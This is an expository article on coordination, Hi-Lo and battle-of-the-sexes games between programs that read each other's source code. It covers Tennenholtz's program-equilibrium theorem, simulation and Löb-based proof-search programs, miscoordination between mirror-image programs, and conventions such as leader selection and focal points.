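# Coordination and battle-of-the-sexes games between agents that can read each other's source code

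## The games, the programs and the problem of choosing an equilibrium

A coordination game has several equilibria, and its players gain by choosing actions that fit together. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both gain if each keeps left or if each keeps right, and they crash otherwise. In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action, and the program reads the source code of the other player's program before acting. Game theorists have studied program games since the 1980s, mainly because such programs can cooperate where ordinary players would betray each other. In a coordination game, the players have no reason to betray each other and good outcomes are easy to identify, but both programs have to reach the same one.

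### Three coordination games

In each game below, two players simultaneously choose A or B. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 chooses the column. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first, then player 2's.

In pure matching, the players care only that their actions agree:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the next game, often called Hi-Lo, they still need to agree, but both do better at A:

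| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a battle of the sexes, each player prefers a different coordinated outcome. The name comes from a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together and disagree about where:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

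Player 1 would like both to play A and player 2 would like both to play B, but each would rather coordinate on the other's favorite than fail to coordinate.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing her own choice while the other's stays the same. In all three games, both playing A is an equilibrium, and so is both playing B. Both playing B is an equilibrium even in Hi-Lo, where both players prefer the outcome of both playing A, because a player who switches to A alone gets 0 instead of 1. The definition covers only changes by one player at a time, so it does not rule out a pair of choices that both players would rather change together.

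Each game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the players randomise. The numbers for the battle of the sexes matter below because they also describe a punishment. Suppose player 2 plays A with probability q. Player 1 expects 2q from playing A and 1 − q from playing B. She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so q = 1/3. By the same reasoning, player 2 is willing to randomise only if player 1 plays A with probability 2/3. Each therefore plays her own favourite with probability 2/3. The probability that both play A is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and the probability that both play B is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so they match 4/9 of the time. Player 1 earns 2 × 2/9 + 1 × 2/9 = 2/3, and player 2 earns the same.

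The mixed equilibrium is a poor result for both players. Each gets 1 even in her worse coordinated outcome, so she would do better by giving way for certain, provided the other player knew it. When the players fail to coordinate, it is usually because both insist (probability 4/9) rather than because both give way (probability 1/9). The mixed equilibrium's one attraction is that it treats the two players alike, which neither coordinated outcome does.

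### Handing the game to programs

Now suppose each player submits a program, p1 for player 1 and p2 for player 2. Each program takes the other's text as input, so player 1's action is p1(p2) and player 2's action is p2(p1), and the original game's payoff table determines what each player earns. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) gives this definition but calls the setting an "open-source game", its other common name, and notes that a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player's move is to choose a program. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe this program-choosing game as a higher-level game between designers, each of whom picks an agent to play the lower-level game for her.

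Two standard assumptions matter for coordination. The first is that the players submit their programs simultaneously, as in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024). Both programs are final before either player can read the other's, so a player can respond to the other's program only through conditions she wrote into her own beforehand. The second is that each program receives the other's exact source code. DiGiovanni and colleagues count this among the field's idealisations and leave weaker kinds of access to later work.

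Every program must also halt, whatever program it faces. Two programs that each begin by running the other, for example, would never act. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), the source of the field's central theorem, uses a small programming language without loops, so every program halts, and assigns a heavily negative payoff to anyone who submits a faulty program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows a looser rule, under which a program that never halts counts as having played some default action.

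Finally, each program can check whether it is playing for player 1 or player 2. In Tennenholtz's language, it does this with the term MY INDEX. A program for battle of the sexes almost always needs this information, because "play my author's favourite" means A for one player and B for the other. The index lets two players submit identical text and still have their programs act differently.

Frameworks differ on where randomising happens. As Critch and colleagues explain, Tennenholtz lets programs randomise while they run, whereas a later framework by Kalai and colleagues keeps the programs deterministic and lets the designers randomise over which program to submit. The discussion below uses Tennenholtz's version unless stated otherwise.

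Most of the early work concerned the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. McAfee in 1984, Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Rubinstein, in a 1998 book, all arrived at what Oesterheld calls "Cooperate with Copies", a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. According to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011), Howard wrote a BASIC program that prints "Same Program" when given a copy of itself and "Different Program" when given anything else. If both players submit Cooperate with Copies, both cooperate. If one player switches to another program in order to defect, the other player's program defects too.

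### Tennenholtz's theorem

Tennenholtz extended the device from the prisoner's dilemma to all finite games. His theorem depends on the minimax value, which is the lowest payoff an opponent can force on a player who responds as well as possible.

If player 2 in the battle of the sexes wants only to hurt player 1, she chooses the probability q of playing A that minimizes player 1's best payoff. Player 1 gets 2q from playing A and 1 − q from playing B, and she picks the action with the larger payoff. Raising q increases the first payoff and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 1/3, where player 1 gets 2/3. Player 2's minimax value is also 2/3, and player 1 holds her to it by playing A with probability 2/3. Each player therefore punishes the other most harshly by playing her own favourite action with probability 2/3. These are also the mixed-equilibrium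 strategies, because in both cases each player mixes so that the other gets the same payoff from either action.

According to the theorem, the payoffs available in program equilibria are exactly the feasible payoffs that give each player at least her minimax value. Payoffs count as feasible here only if the players can produce them by each choosing an action or randomising independently. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an even split of 3/2 each in the battle of the sexes, which requires a coin flip that both programs can see.

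The proof consists of a program. In the general version, the text contains a profile of strategies that the players are to follow and, for each player, the strategies with which the others hold her to her minimax value. For the battle of the sexes with both playing A as the agreed profile, it comes down to this:

```
if OTHER_PROGRAM == MY_PROGRAM:
    play A
else if MY_INDEX == 1:
    play A with probability 2/3, otherwise B
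else:
    play A with probability 1/3, otherwise B
```

If both players submit this text, the comparison succeeds, both programs play A, and the payoffs are (2, 1). Player 1 has her best outcome and no reason to change anything. Player 2 has a motive to try, since she would earn 2 if both played B. Suppose that she submits "always B" instead. Player 1's program finds that the texts differ and plays A with probability 2/3, so player 2 matches on B one time in three and earns 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. If she submits "always A" she matches two times in three and earns 1 × 2/3, the same amount. No other program does better, however clever its reasoning about player 1's code, because it must finally play A or B and both are worth 2/3 against that mix. She earned 1 before she deviated, so she stays. (The comparison is so literal that a stray space in her text would set off the punishment too.)

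Punishing also lowers the punisher's own payoff. Against "always B", player 1's payoff falls from 2 to 1/3. In ordinary play this would make the threat doubtful, since a player who has seen the deviation might prefer to give in. Here player 1 committed to the punishment when she submitted her program, so she can't give in later.

The other half of the theorem is that no program equilibrium can give a player less than her minimax value. In the battle of the sexes, player 1 can guarantee herself her minimax value of 2/3 by submitting a program that ignores the other's code and plays A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. If player 2's program plays A, she gets 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, and if it plays B, she gets 1 × 2/3 = 2/3. An outcome that gave her less could not be an equilibrium, because she would switch to this program. She protects herself by playing mostly B, the action she likes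 less, but punishes player 2 by playing mostly A.

Similar theorems, called folk theorems, were already known for repeated games. When the same players repeat a game forever, nearly any outcome can be an equilibrium, because the players can punish a deviator in later rounds. Van der Hoek and colleagues call Tennenholtz's result a version of this theorem for programs, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, also classify it as a folk theorem. Programs that compare their texts can punish a deviation in the same single play, so they don't need later rounds.

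### More equilibria than before

Letting the programs read each other helps in the prisoner's dilemma because it makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, which it is not in the original game. In a coordination game, both playing A and both playing B are already equilibria. One might hope that code-reading would at least eliminate some equilibria.

Letting programs read each other's source code removes none of the original game's equilibria. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every Nash equilibrium in definite actions survives as a pair of constant programs, which play the same action whatever the other program is. If player 1 submits "always A", any program player 2 submits will play either A or B against it, earning her 1 or 0. "Always A" already earns her 1. So the two constant programs are a program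 equilibrium, and so are the two that always play B. By the same reasoning, the mixed equilibrium survives if programs may randomise. The bad outcome in Hi-Lo also survives. Two programs that always play B earn 1 each, and neither player can do better by changing only their own program, even though both could have submitted programs that read each other and play A.

Duclaux and colleagues also show that this survival doesn't depend on how much of the other's code a program can see. Under any degree of visibility, a pair of constant programs is an equilibrium if and only if the actions they play are an equilibrium of the original game. If each player can always change what her program does without the other program detecting it, the outcomes of program equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs are exactly the original game's pure-strategy equilibria. Code-reading therefore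 adds outcomes only through programs that detect a deviation and respond to it. Coordinated outcomes don't need such programs because they are already equilibria of the original game.

In a coordination game, most of the equilibria that reading source code adds are bad. For example, the first branch of the text-comparison program could be "toss a fair coin, privately, and play what it shows" instead of "play A". Two copies then match half the time, and each player earns 2 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 3/4. This would not be an equilibrium of the original game, because player 1 could earn 1 by playing A for certain against the other's coin. In the program game, a player who switches is punished and earns 2/3, which is less than 3/4, so neither player gains by switching.

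The coin can also be biased. Suppose both copies play A with probability t, each randomising independently. Player 1 then earns 2t² + (1 − t)² and player 2 earns t² + 2(1 − t)². Neither payoff falls below 2/3, so every t from 0 to 1 gives a program equilibrium. The original game has three equilibria, but the program game has a continuous range of them, from both playing B at t = 0 to both playing A at t = 1. For any t strictly between 0 and 1, at least one of these endpoints is better for both players.

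Deterministic programs also allow an even worse program equilibrium, in which the players never coordinate. Suppose each player can choose "always A", "always B" or a contrary program. The contrary program plays its author's favourite action against an exact copy of itself. Against any other program, it predicts that program's action and plays the opposite. Two contrary programs always mismatch, because their authors have different favourites, so both players earn nothing. Neither player gains by switching to a constant program, because the other's program would predict its action and mismatch that too. A player whose program could randomise as it ran would escape this, since the protective mix above guarantees her 2/3 even against a program that reads her source code.

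Equilibrium selection is the question of which of several equilibria the players reach. Equilibrium analysis alone rules out fewer outcomes when players can read each other's code, because both coordinated outcomes remain equilibria in the program game and many new equilibria appear.

### Two authors who write separately

Tennenholtz's theorem shows that a suitable pair of programs exists for each of these outcomes. It does not address whether two people who write their programs separately will submit such a pair.

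Suppose that both players know the theorem and use the text-comparison program. Player 1 writes "play A" in the first branch, and Player 2, with as much justification, writes "play B". Their texts differ by one letter, so each program finds that the other is not a copy and punishes. The two punishments together are the mixed equilibrium, in which the players match 4/9 of the time and each have an expected payoff of 2/3. If both had submitted the same version, each would have received at least 1. This can happen even without a conflict of interest. In pure matching, the players do not care which letter they write, but if they happen to write different ones, the harshest punishment is for each program to flip a fair coin, and they match only half the time.

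DiGiovanni and colleagues use the term miscoordination for failures of this kind, in which each program plays its part of some equilibrium but the parts belong to different equilibria. They observe that the earlier literature concentrated on the Nash equilibria of program games and did not study failure to reach one. Critch and colleagues make the related criticism that designers who cannot foresee the outcome of even a single game between their agents can hardly be in equilibrium with one another. They have in mind programs that search for mathematical proofs about each other, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The objection does not apply to the text-comparison program, since anyone can see what it will do against any opponent. Two designers who use it can still fail to coordinate, because even if they know what every pair of programs would do, neither knows which program the other is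 about to submit.

For this reason DiGiovanni and colleagues drop the assumption that the players are in a Nash equilibrium. They require only that each player submit the best program given her beliefs about the other's program, and they call the result a subjective equilibrium. Their example has two AI assistants settling the time of a meeting, but it carries over to the battle of the sexes. Player 1 thinks that player 2 has probably written a cautious program, which plays B in general but yields and plays A if it reads the text "always A". Her best program against that is "always A". Player 2 believes the same about player 1, with A and B swapped, and submits "always B". Each had good reason to expect a program that would read hers and yield, but both submitted programs ignore their input, so the players fail to coordinate and get 0 each.

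## Deciding how a program recognises a partner

Both programs in that example ignored their input. The obvious fix, having each program read the other and match its move, does not determine the outcome, because the programs match whether both play A or both play B.

Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, study rules of this kind, which map the other player's action to one's own. In their example, two people decide whether to go on vacation. If each follows the rule "I go if you go, and I stay if you stay", both going and both staying fit the rules. If one person's rule is to match and the other's is to do the opposite, no outcome fits. They call both situations disagreements, unless one of the fitting outcomes is best for everyone. Two players who both use the matching rule would therefore agree on A in Hi-Lo but disagree in the battle of the sexes. In the basic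 model, a disagreement gives both players the worst payoff, though Bastianello and Ismail note that players with a common understanding could toss a coin instead.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) make a similar complaint about van der Hoek and colleagues, who look for combinations of actions consistent with both programs' rules. Often there are several such combinations or none, so looking for them does not amount to an algorithm. An actual program has to output something, so if two programs are both trying to match, some further detail of their code must decide between A and B.

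The deciding detail depends on whether the programs compare source texts, simulate each other, or search for proofs about each other. To test each method, suppose that player 1's author chose A as the default action and player 2's author chose B.

### Comparing texts

The text-comparison program from Tennenholtz's theorem checks only the characters of the other program's text, not what the program does when it runs. If player 2's author renames a variable from `count` to `n`, her program behaves exactly as before, but the comparison fails and both programs use their fall-backs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a similar example for the prisoner's dilemma, where a program of this type defects against a version of itself that differs only in a comment.

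An author can make the check less strict by having her program delete comments and spacing and rename all variables in a standard way before comparing source code. The program would then ignore differences in formatting and variable names, but it would still reject a partner that produces the same behaviour with a different algorithm. A check for identical behaviour would accept that partner, but no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike.

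Barasz and colleagues consider another patch, giving the program a list of acceptable partners. Its programmer must then include only programs that would accept hers in return. They find this brittle too, and they object that the programmer has to do all the relevant reasoning in advance, because the program can't work out for itself that an unfamiliar partner is suitable.

None of this helps when the authors choose different defaults, because the texts then differ in substance and the two programs punish each other. A gentler fall-back can make things even worse. If each author also uses her default as the fall-back, Player 1's program plays A whether or not its opponent is a copy, while Player 2's program always plays B, so the two never match.

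### Simulating the other program

A program can instead run the other program and see what it does, but two programs that both begin this way never halt. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a small probability of stopping, here called e. His program is for the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates when it stops. The version for a matching game is:

```
with probability e:
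    play DEFAULT
otherwise:
    run OTHER_PROGRAM against this program
    play whatever it played
```

Two such programs halt with probability 1, because every simulation in the chain has the same chance of being the last. A chain contains 1/e − 1 simulations on average, or nine if e is 1/10. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

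If both authors chose A as the default, both programs always play A, because every chain of simulations ends in A and each program further up the chain copies it. Spacing, variable names and programming style make no difference, since the simulator uses only the other program's output. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation also works on programs that are hard to interpret and may be impossible to prove anything about, such as large neural networks.

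However, a simulation is a separate run of the other program from the one that determines the payoffs. For a deterministic program the two runs agree, so with probability at least 1 − e a simulator matches any deterministic program that halts against it. (In the battle of the sexes, player 2 can exploit this. If the simulator's default is A, she can submit "always B" for an expected payoff of 2(1 − e), which is more than the 1 she gets from both playing A whenever e is below 1/2.) Two simulators both toss coins, so the action in one's simulation may differ from the action the other actually plays.

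With different defaults, this matters a great deal. Let a be the probability that player 1's program plays A, and b the probability that player 2's program does. Player 1's program plays A if it stops immediately, or if it runs a simulation in which player 2's program plays A. Player 2's program plays A only if it runs a simulation in which player 1's program plays A. If all the coins are independent, then

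a = e + (1 − e)b and b = (1 − e)a.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = e + (1 − e)²a, and therefore

a = 1/(2 − e) and b = (1 − e)/(2 − e).

For e = 1/10, player 1's program plays A with probability a = 10/19 and player 2's with probability b = 9/19. They match with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 2(1 − e)/(2 − e)², which is 0.499 for e = 1/10 and approaches 1/2 as e shrinks. So although the players can read each other's code, they match about as often as they would by each privately tossing a fair coin.

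They match equally often on A and on B, so in the battle of the sexes each earns 3(1 − e)/(2 − e)², or about 0.75. This isn't a program equilibrium. Player 2 could change her default to A and receive 1 for certain, and Player 1 could do the same by changing her default to B. If both change, they are in the same situation with A and B swapped.

The problem may be that the programs' coins are independent, so suppose instead that both programs read a single public sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the first number to decide whether to stop, any program it simulates uses the next number, and so on down the chain. If both programs use the same e, their chains now have the same length.

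Two programs with different defaults never match when their simulation chains are equally long. If player 1's program defaults to A, player 2's defaults to B, and both stop at once, they play (A, B), where the first letter is player 1's action. If both run one simulation before stopping, each copies the other's default, and they play (B, A). With two simulations they play (A, B) again. In general, a program plays its own default after an even number of simulations and the other program's default after an odd number. The two programs therefore match only if one chain is even and the other odd, which happens about half the time with independent coins and never with shared coins.

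This derivation uses a simple scheme for sharing coins, so it is worth checking against the one that Cooper and colleagues define. Their program also reads a public sequence, and it counts the numbers before the first one below e. If this count, T, is zero, the program acts on an empty history. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, at each of the T earlier steps by giving them the sequence with some of its first entries removed. This produces a history of T rounds, which a policy written by the program's author turns into an action.

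The simulator above corresponds to the policy "play the default on an empty history, and otherwise copy the other player's last action". Under that policy, the simulated rounds alternate between (A, B) and (B, A), starting with (A, B), as they do when two tit-for-tat players open with different moves. The programs mismatch in every round, so they mismatch in whichever one the public sequence picks as the real one. The result therefore also holds for the copying policy in their framework.

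It does not hold for every policy, because the policies may also use the whole history and the first public random number. Suppose both authors write "from the second round on, play what player 1 played in the first round". Both programs can read that player 1 played A, and they match whenever T is at least 1, which has probability 1 − e. But if player 2's author writes "what player 2 played in the first round" instead, the programs play (A, B) in every round. The authors therefore still need the same rule for using the shared history.

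Looking further back also takes more computing time, because each simulated program simulates the earlier steps again. For small e, the expected running time is infinite even though the programs halt with probability 1. Cooper and colleagues show that storing and reusing the results makes the expected running time polynomial in 1/e.

### Searching for proofs

The third method is to look for a mathematical proof of what the other program will do. In the simplest version, described by Critch and colleagues, a program checks every string up to some length to see whether any is a valid proof of a statement such as "the other program plays A against me". With a limit of ten characters, the search fails even against a program that always plays the same action, because the proof doesn't fit, but a billion characters would be ample. The search time grows exponentially with the limit, so a practical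 program would have to try promising proofs first.

Suppose that both programs play A if they find a proof that the other plays A, and B if they don't. If the length limit on proofs is large enough, both programs find the proof and play A. The reasoning appears circular, since each program plays A only after proving that the other does. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty about the prisoner's dilemma version, around 95% guessed that the search would end without a proof and both programs would defect.

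The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. It applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If such a system proves "if S has a proof in this system, then S is true" for some statement S, then it also proves S. Anyone who trusts the system believes this conditional for every statement, but a consistent system can prove it only for some statements, namely those it proves anyway.

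Let S be "both programs play A". Suppose there is a proof of S. Then there is also a proof that player 2's program plays A, and player 1's program finds it and plays A. By the same reasoning, player 2's program plays A, so S is true. This argument relies only on the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove that if there is a proof of S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves S, so each program finds a proof that the other plays A and plays A itself.

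Critch and colleagues sketch the theorem's proof using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." Anyone who verified the sentence could then verify that the agents cooperate. The agents would then cooperate, because they are programmed to act on such a proof. This is what the sentence claims, so the sentence is true, and the reasoning just given verifies it without an endless regress of programs reasoning about programs.

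The theorem can produce bad outcomes as well as good ones. Critch and colleagues also consider a seemingly more generous program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other defects. Two copies of it defect against each other, because "both defect" is now the statement that makes itself true. In the matching game, two copies of "play A unless there is a proof that the other plays B" both play B, even though A is their default. Barasz and colleagues make the same point about their program FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent beforehand, and the choice of which action requires a proof determines which one occurs.

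An author who wants to match on either action can have the program search for both:

```
if there is a proof that OTHER_PROGRAM plays A:
    play A
else if there is a proof that OTHER_PROGRAM plays B:
    play B
else:
    play DEFAULT
```

If both programs search for A first, the argument from Löb's theorem still applies and both play A. This holds even if one author chose A as her default and the other chose B, because neither program reaches its default. This is an improvement on simulation, where the same two defaults led to a bad outcome, but the authors now have to agree on the order of the searches.

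### When the search orders clash

In the battle of the sexes, a natural choice for each author is to have her program check for her own favourite action first and use it as the default. Player 1's program would look for a proof that the other program plays A, then for a proof that it plays B, and play A if it finds neither. Player 2's program would do the same with A and B swapped.

Logicians can work out mechanically what such programs do, at least if proofs can be any length, using a method called Kripke semantics. They evaluate the programs on a series of levels, numbered from 0. At each level, "there is a proof of S" counts as true if S holds at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every search for a proof succeeds there. The programs' behaviour eventually stops changing from level to level, and this final behaviour is what the programs actually do. Barasz and colleagues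 use this method, and two of them wrote a computer program that checks their results with it.

| Level | Player 1's program | Player 2's program | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The search for A succeeds automatically, so it plays A | The search for B succeeds automatically, so it plays B | (A, B) |
| 1 | The other played B at level 0. The search for A fails, the search for B succeeds, and it plays B | The other played A at level 0. The search for B fails, the search for A succeeds, and it plays A | (B, A) |
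| 2 | The other has played B and A at lower levels, so both searches fail and it plays its default, A | The other has played A and B at lower levels, so both searches fail and it plays its default, B | (A, B) |
| 3 and up | As at level 2 | As at level 2 | (A, B) |

Neither program finds a proof about the other, so each plays its author's favourite. The outcome is (A, B), and both players get 0.

The table also gives the outcome for other defaults. Levels 0 and 1 do not involve the defaults, and from level 2 on only the defaults matter. So when the search orders are opposite, the programs play their defaults. If both authors had chosen A as the default, the programs would match on A without either proving that the other plays it. If each author had chosen the other's favourite, the programs would play (B, A) and mismatch again.

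Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that a program and its mirror image always play opposite actions, even when their searches have a length limit. A program's mirror image is the same program with the names of the two actions swapped everywhere, including in the statements it tries to prove. Player 2's program above is the mirror image of player 1's, so they always mismatch.

The theorem settles a question that Critch and colleagues had left open about two programs playing each other. The first defects unless it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and the second cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other defects. The natural argument from symmetry had a gap, because the part of the program that checks proofs does not swap the two actions and might have treated them differently. Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by specifying a proof system in which the actions stand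 for the numbers 0 and 1, but the axioms do not determine which is which. Swapping the actions' names then turns any proof into another proof of the same length. In this system the first program defects and the second cooperates, each taking its default action. They verified the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

Their theorem shows that the mirrored pair mismatches, but not whether it plays (A, B) or (B, A). The outcome can be worked out from the fact that a sound proof system proves only true statements. If a program finds a proof about the other's action, it plays that same action, so two programs of this kind can mismatch only if all their searches fail and their defaults differ. Since the mirrored pair does mismatch, each program plays its default, and the outcome is (A, B) whatever the length limit.

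Two people can write matching programs based on the same idea, with the same proof system and the same amount of computing time. If they differ only in which action they call the natural one, their programs are certain to fail. The simulators that shared a coin failed because of the same symmetry, since they were also mirror images of each other and had identical random numbers.

A program that uses its player index can coordinate with its mirror image, the same program with A and B swapped, because the swap leaves the index unchanged. For example, the mirror image of "play my author's favourite" is "play the other author's favourite". If player 1 favours A and submits the first program, and player 2 submits the second, both programs play A.

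### Proof search beyond the prisoner's dilemma

Barasz and colleagues define a modal agent, roughly, as a program whose action depends only on what it can prove about how the other program acts towards it and towards certain simpler programs. In their list of open problems, they note that the natural counterparts of these agents turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game and offer no insight into how to resolve it.

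Alex Mennen later extended the definition to arbitrary games in *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*. In this version, an agent must know which player it is acting for. It also needs several formulas instead of one, and exactly one of them must be true, which determines the agent's action. The evaluation by levels still works because each formula can change its truth value only a finite number of times.

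The extension can leave games that call for randomness without an equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if the actions match and the other wins if they differ. For any finite collection of modal agents on one side, there is an agent for the other side that beats them all. Each player can therefore find a reply that wins with probability as close to 1 as she likes, even if her opponent chooses an agent at random, so no equilibrium exists. Mennen solves this by letting the agents themselves randomise and prove inequalities about each other's probabilities. Every game then has an equilibrium, because agents can ignore each other and play an equilibrium of the original game.

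Another construction improves on such an equilibrium by starting with a set of strategies that is better for all the players. Each agent follows its part if it can prove that the others follow theirs, and otherwise behaves as it would have in the old equilibrium. Löb's theorem guarantees that the agents find the proofs. In the battle of the sexes, this could take the players from the mixed equilibrium, worth 2/3 to each, to both playing A or both playing B. The construction works equally well with either target, but every agent must contain the same one from the start.

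*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* also shows that modal agents can produce any correlated pattern of actions, including an even split between both playing A and both playing B. Player 1 picks one of these two outcomes at random and submits an agent that encodes it in its behaviour at low levels of the evaluation, where it can't affect the agent's final action. Player 2's agent reads the outcome from that behaviour and plays the corresponding action. Each player earns 3/2 on average. This isn't an equilibrium in the battle of the sexes, because player 1 would do better by always submitting the agent that encodes "both play A".

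Mennen left open whether every game has an efficient equilibrium between randomising modal agents. A commenter on the post thought modal combat was increasingly deprecated in favour of studying decision theory through logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

### Partners who use different methods

Proof-based programs can recognise partners whose source code looks nothing like their own. According to Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems, even ones that contradict each other, as long as both systems share a core strong enough for the argument from Löb's theorem.

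To see whether the tolerance extends to different algorithms, Oesterheld compared four programs for the prisoner's dilemma. The first is the simulator with random stopping. The other three search for proofs. The second program looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates, and the third only for a proof that the opponent cooperates if the program itself does. The fourth looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it and also defects, with high enough probability, against a program that always defects. Any two of the four cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium, if the simulator's stopping probability is small enough to satisfy the fourth program's second condition. The program that compares texts cooperates with none of them.

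The same reasoning applies to a matching game when both programmers have the same action in mind. Suppose player 1's program searches for a proof that the other program plays A, and player 2's program is a simulator with default A. If player 1's program plays A, so does the simulator, since it either stops at A or copies A. A proof that the simulator plays A would therefore lead player 1's program to play A, and the simulator would then play A too. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the simulator provably plays A, so both programs play A.

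Everyone who writes a cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma aims for mutual cooperation, so Oesterheld's four different designs could share that target without any agreement between their authors. Simulation and proof search allow for differences in wording and algorithm, but text comparison does not. In pure matching or the battle of the sexes, two authors have no such target in common, and no method of reading code can settle whether they should write A or B as the program's action.

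## Choosing a convention when the players' interests agree

In pure matching, two authors who have not agreed on a letter can still succeed if one submits a constant program and the other a follower program, which works out what its opponent will play and matches it. A follower that meets another follower has nothing to match, so its author must also give it a default. Suppose, for simplicity, that two followers recognise each other and both play their defaults. In this table, 1 means that the programs match and 0 that they don't:

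| | Always A | Always B | Follower, default A | Follower, default B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always A** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Always B** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Follower, default A** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Follower, default B** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A constant program and a follower always match, two different constants never do, and two followers match only if their defaults agree. (With clashing defaults, followers that simulate each other match about half the time, and followers that search for proofs match only if they search in the same order.)

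Each program matches three of the four, so neither leading nor following is better in general. Suppose that a fraction f of the programs an author might face are followers, and that each kind is evenly split between A and B. A constant program then matches with probability f + (1 − f)/2, and a follower with probability (1 − f) + f/2. Following is better if f is below 1/2, and leading is better if it is above. Each author wants to take the opposite role from the other, so they now have to coordinate on different roles instead of on the same letter.

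That is progress, because the players already differ in one respect, namely their numbers. Both authors can submit this program:

```
if MY_INDEX == 1:
    play LETTER
else:
    run OTHER_PROGRAM against this program
    play whatever it played
```

Player 1's program plays its letter without running anything, so player 2's simulation of it halts immediately. The two programs can contain different letters, because only player 1's letter matters. Agreeing on a leader helps more as the number of actions grows. If the players must name the same number from 1 to 100, the programmers only need to agree in advance on which player leads, not on a number.

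The two authors still need to agree on which player leads. If each thinks her own player leads, both programs play their own letters. If each thinks the other player leads, each program runs the other and neither halts. "Player 1 leads" is an easy guess only because 1 comes before 2. If the players were called Spades and Clubs, one author might let Spades lead because spades outrank clubs in bridge, while the other let Clubs lead because it comes first alphabetically.

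### Letting the texts decide who leads

The source codes can also assign the roles, even if the players have no numbers. Two different texts always have an alphabetical order, and both programs can see both texts:

```
if MY_PROGRAM == OTHER_PROGRAM or MY_PROGRAM comes first alphabetically:
    play LETTER
else:
    run OTHER_PROGRAM against this program
    play whatever it played
```

Suppose player 1's program sets LETTER to A, player 2's sets it to B, and the texts are otherwise identical. The version with A comes first, so it plays A. The other program runs it, gets A, and plays A too. Tennenholtz's text-comparison program would have punished the same one-letter difference. Renaming a variable or adding a comment may change which program comes first, but both will still play the same letter. If the texts are identical, both programs play the same letter because they contain the same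 LETTER setting.

In a pure matching game, nobody minds who leads, but in the battle of the sexes the leader gets her favourite outcome, so authors would compete to have the earlier text.

The rule can fail against a program that doesn't use it. If the opponent is "always B" and its text comes later in the alphabet, the ordering program leads with A and they mismatch. The rule could instead let the shorter text lead and use alphabetical order only to break ties. Most constant programs are very short, so they would lead and the ordering program would follow, but a constant program padded with long comments would still cause a mismatch.

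Ordering programs by length and ordering them alphabetically are both reasonable, but both authors need to use the same rule. If one orders by length and the other alphabetically, both programs may act as leader, or both may act as follower and simulate each other forever. A limit on simulation would make them halt, but they would then fall back on defaults, which the authors have not agreed on either. The ordering rule is therefore itself a convention, but authors would need to agree on it only once, because the same rule works for every matching game, however many actions it has.

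### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often solve such problems by choosing an option that stands out. This option is a focal point if each person expects the other to choose it for that reason. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they choose the same number from 1 to 100. If both chose at random, they would match one time in a hundred. People do much better because they often choose 1, 50 or 100, although no number pays more than any other.

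Very short programs can also stand out, because there are so few of them. Shortness favours constant programs over followers, but it doesn't distinguish "always A" from "always B", which are equally long. Players can use the labels to break the tie, since A is the first letter of the alphabet.

A design can also become focal because many people know it or would think of it. Several authors independently invented Cooperate with Copies, for example. However, for programs that compare texts, a published standard that programmers can copy is more useful than a well-known idea.

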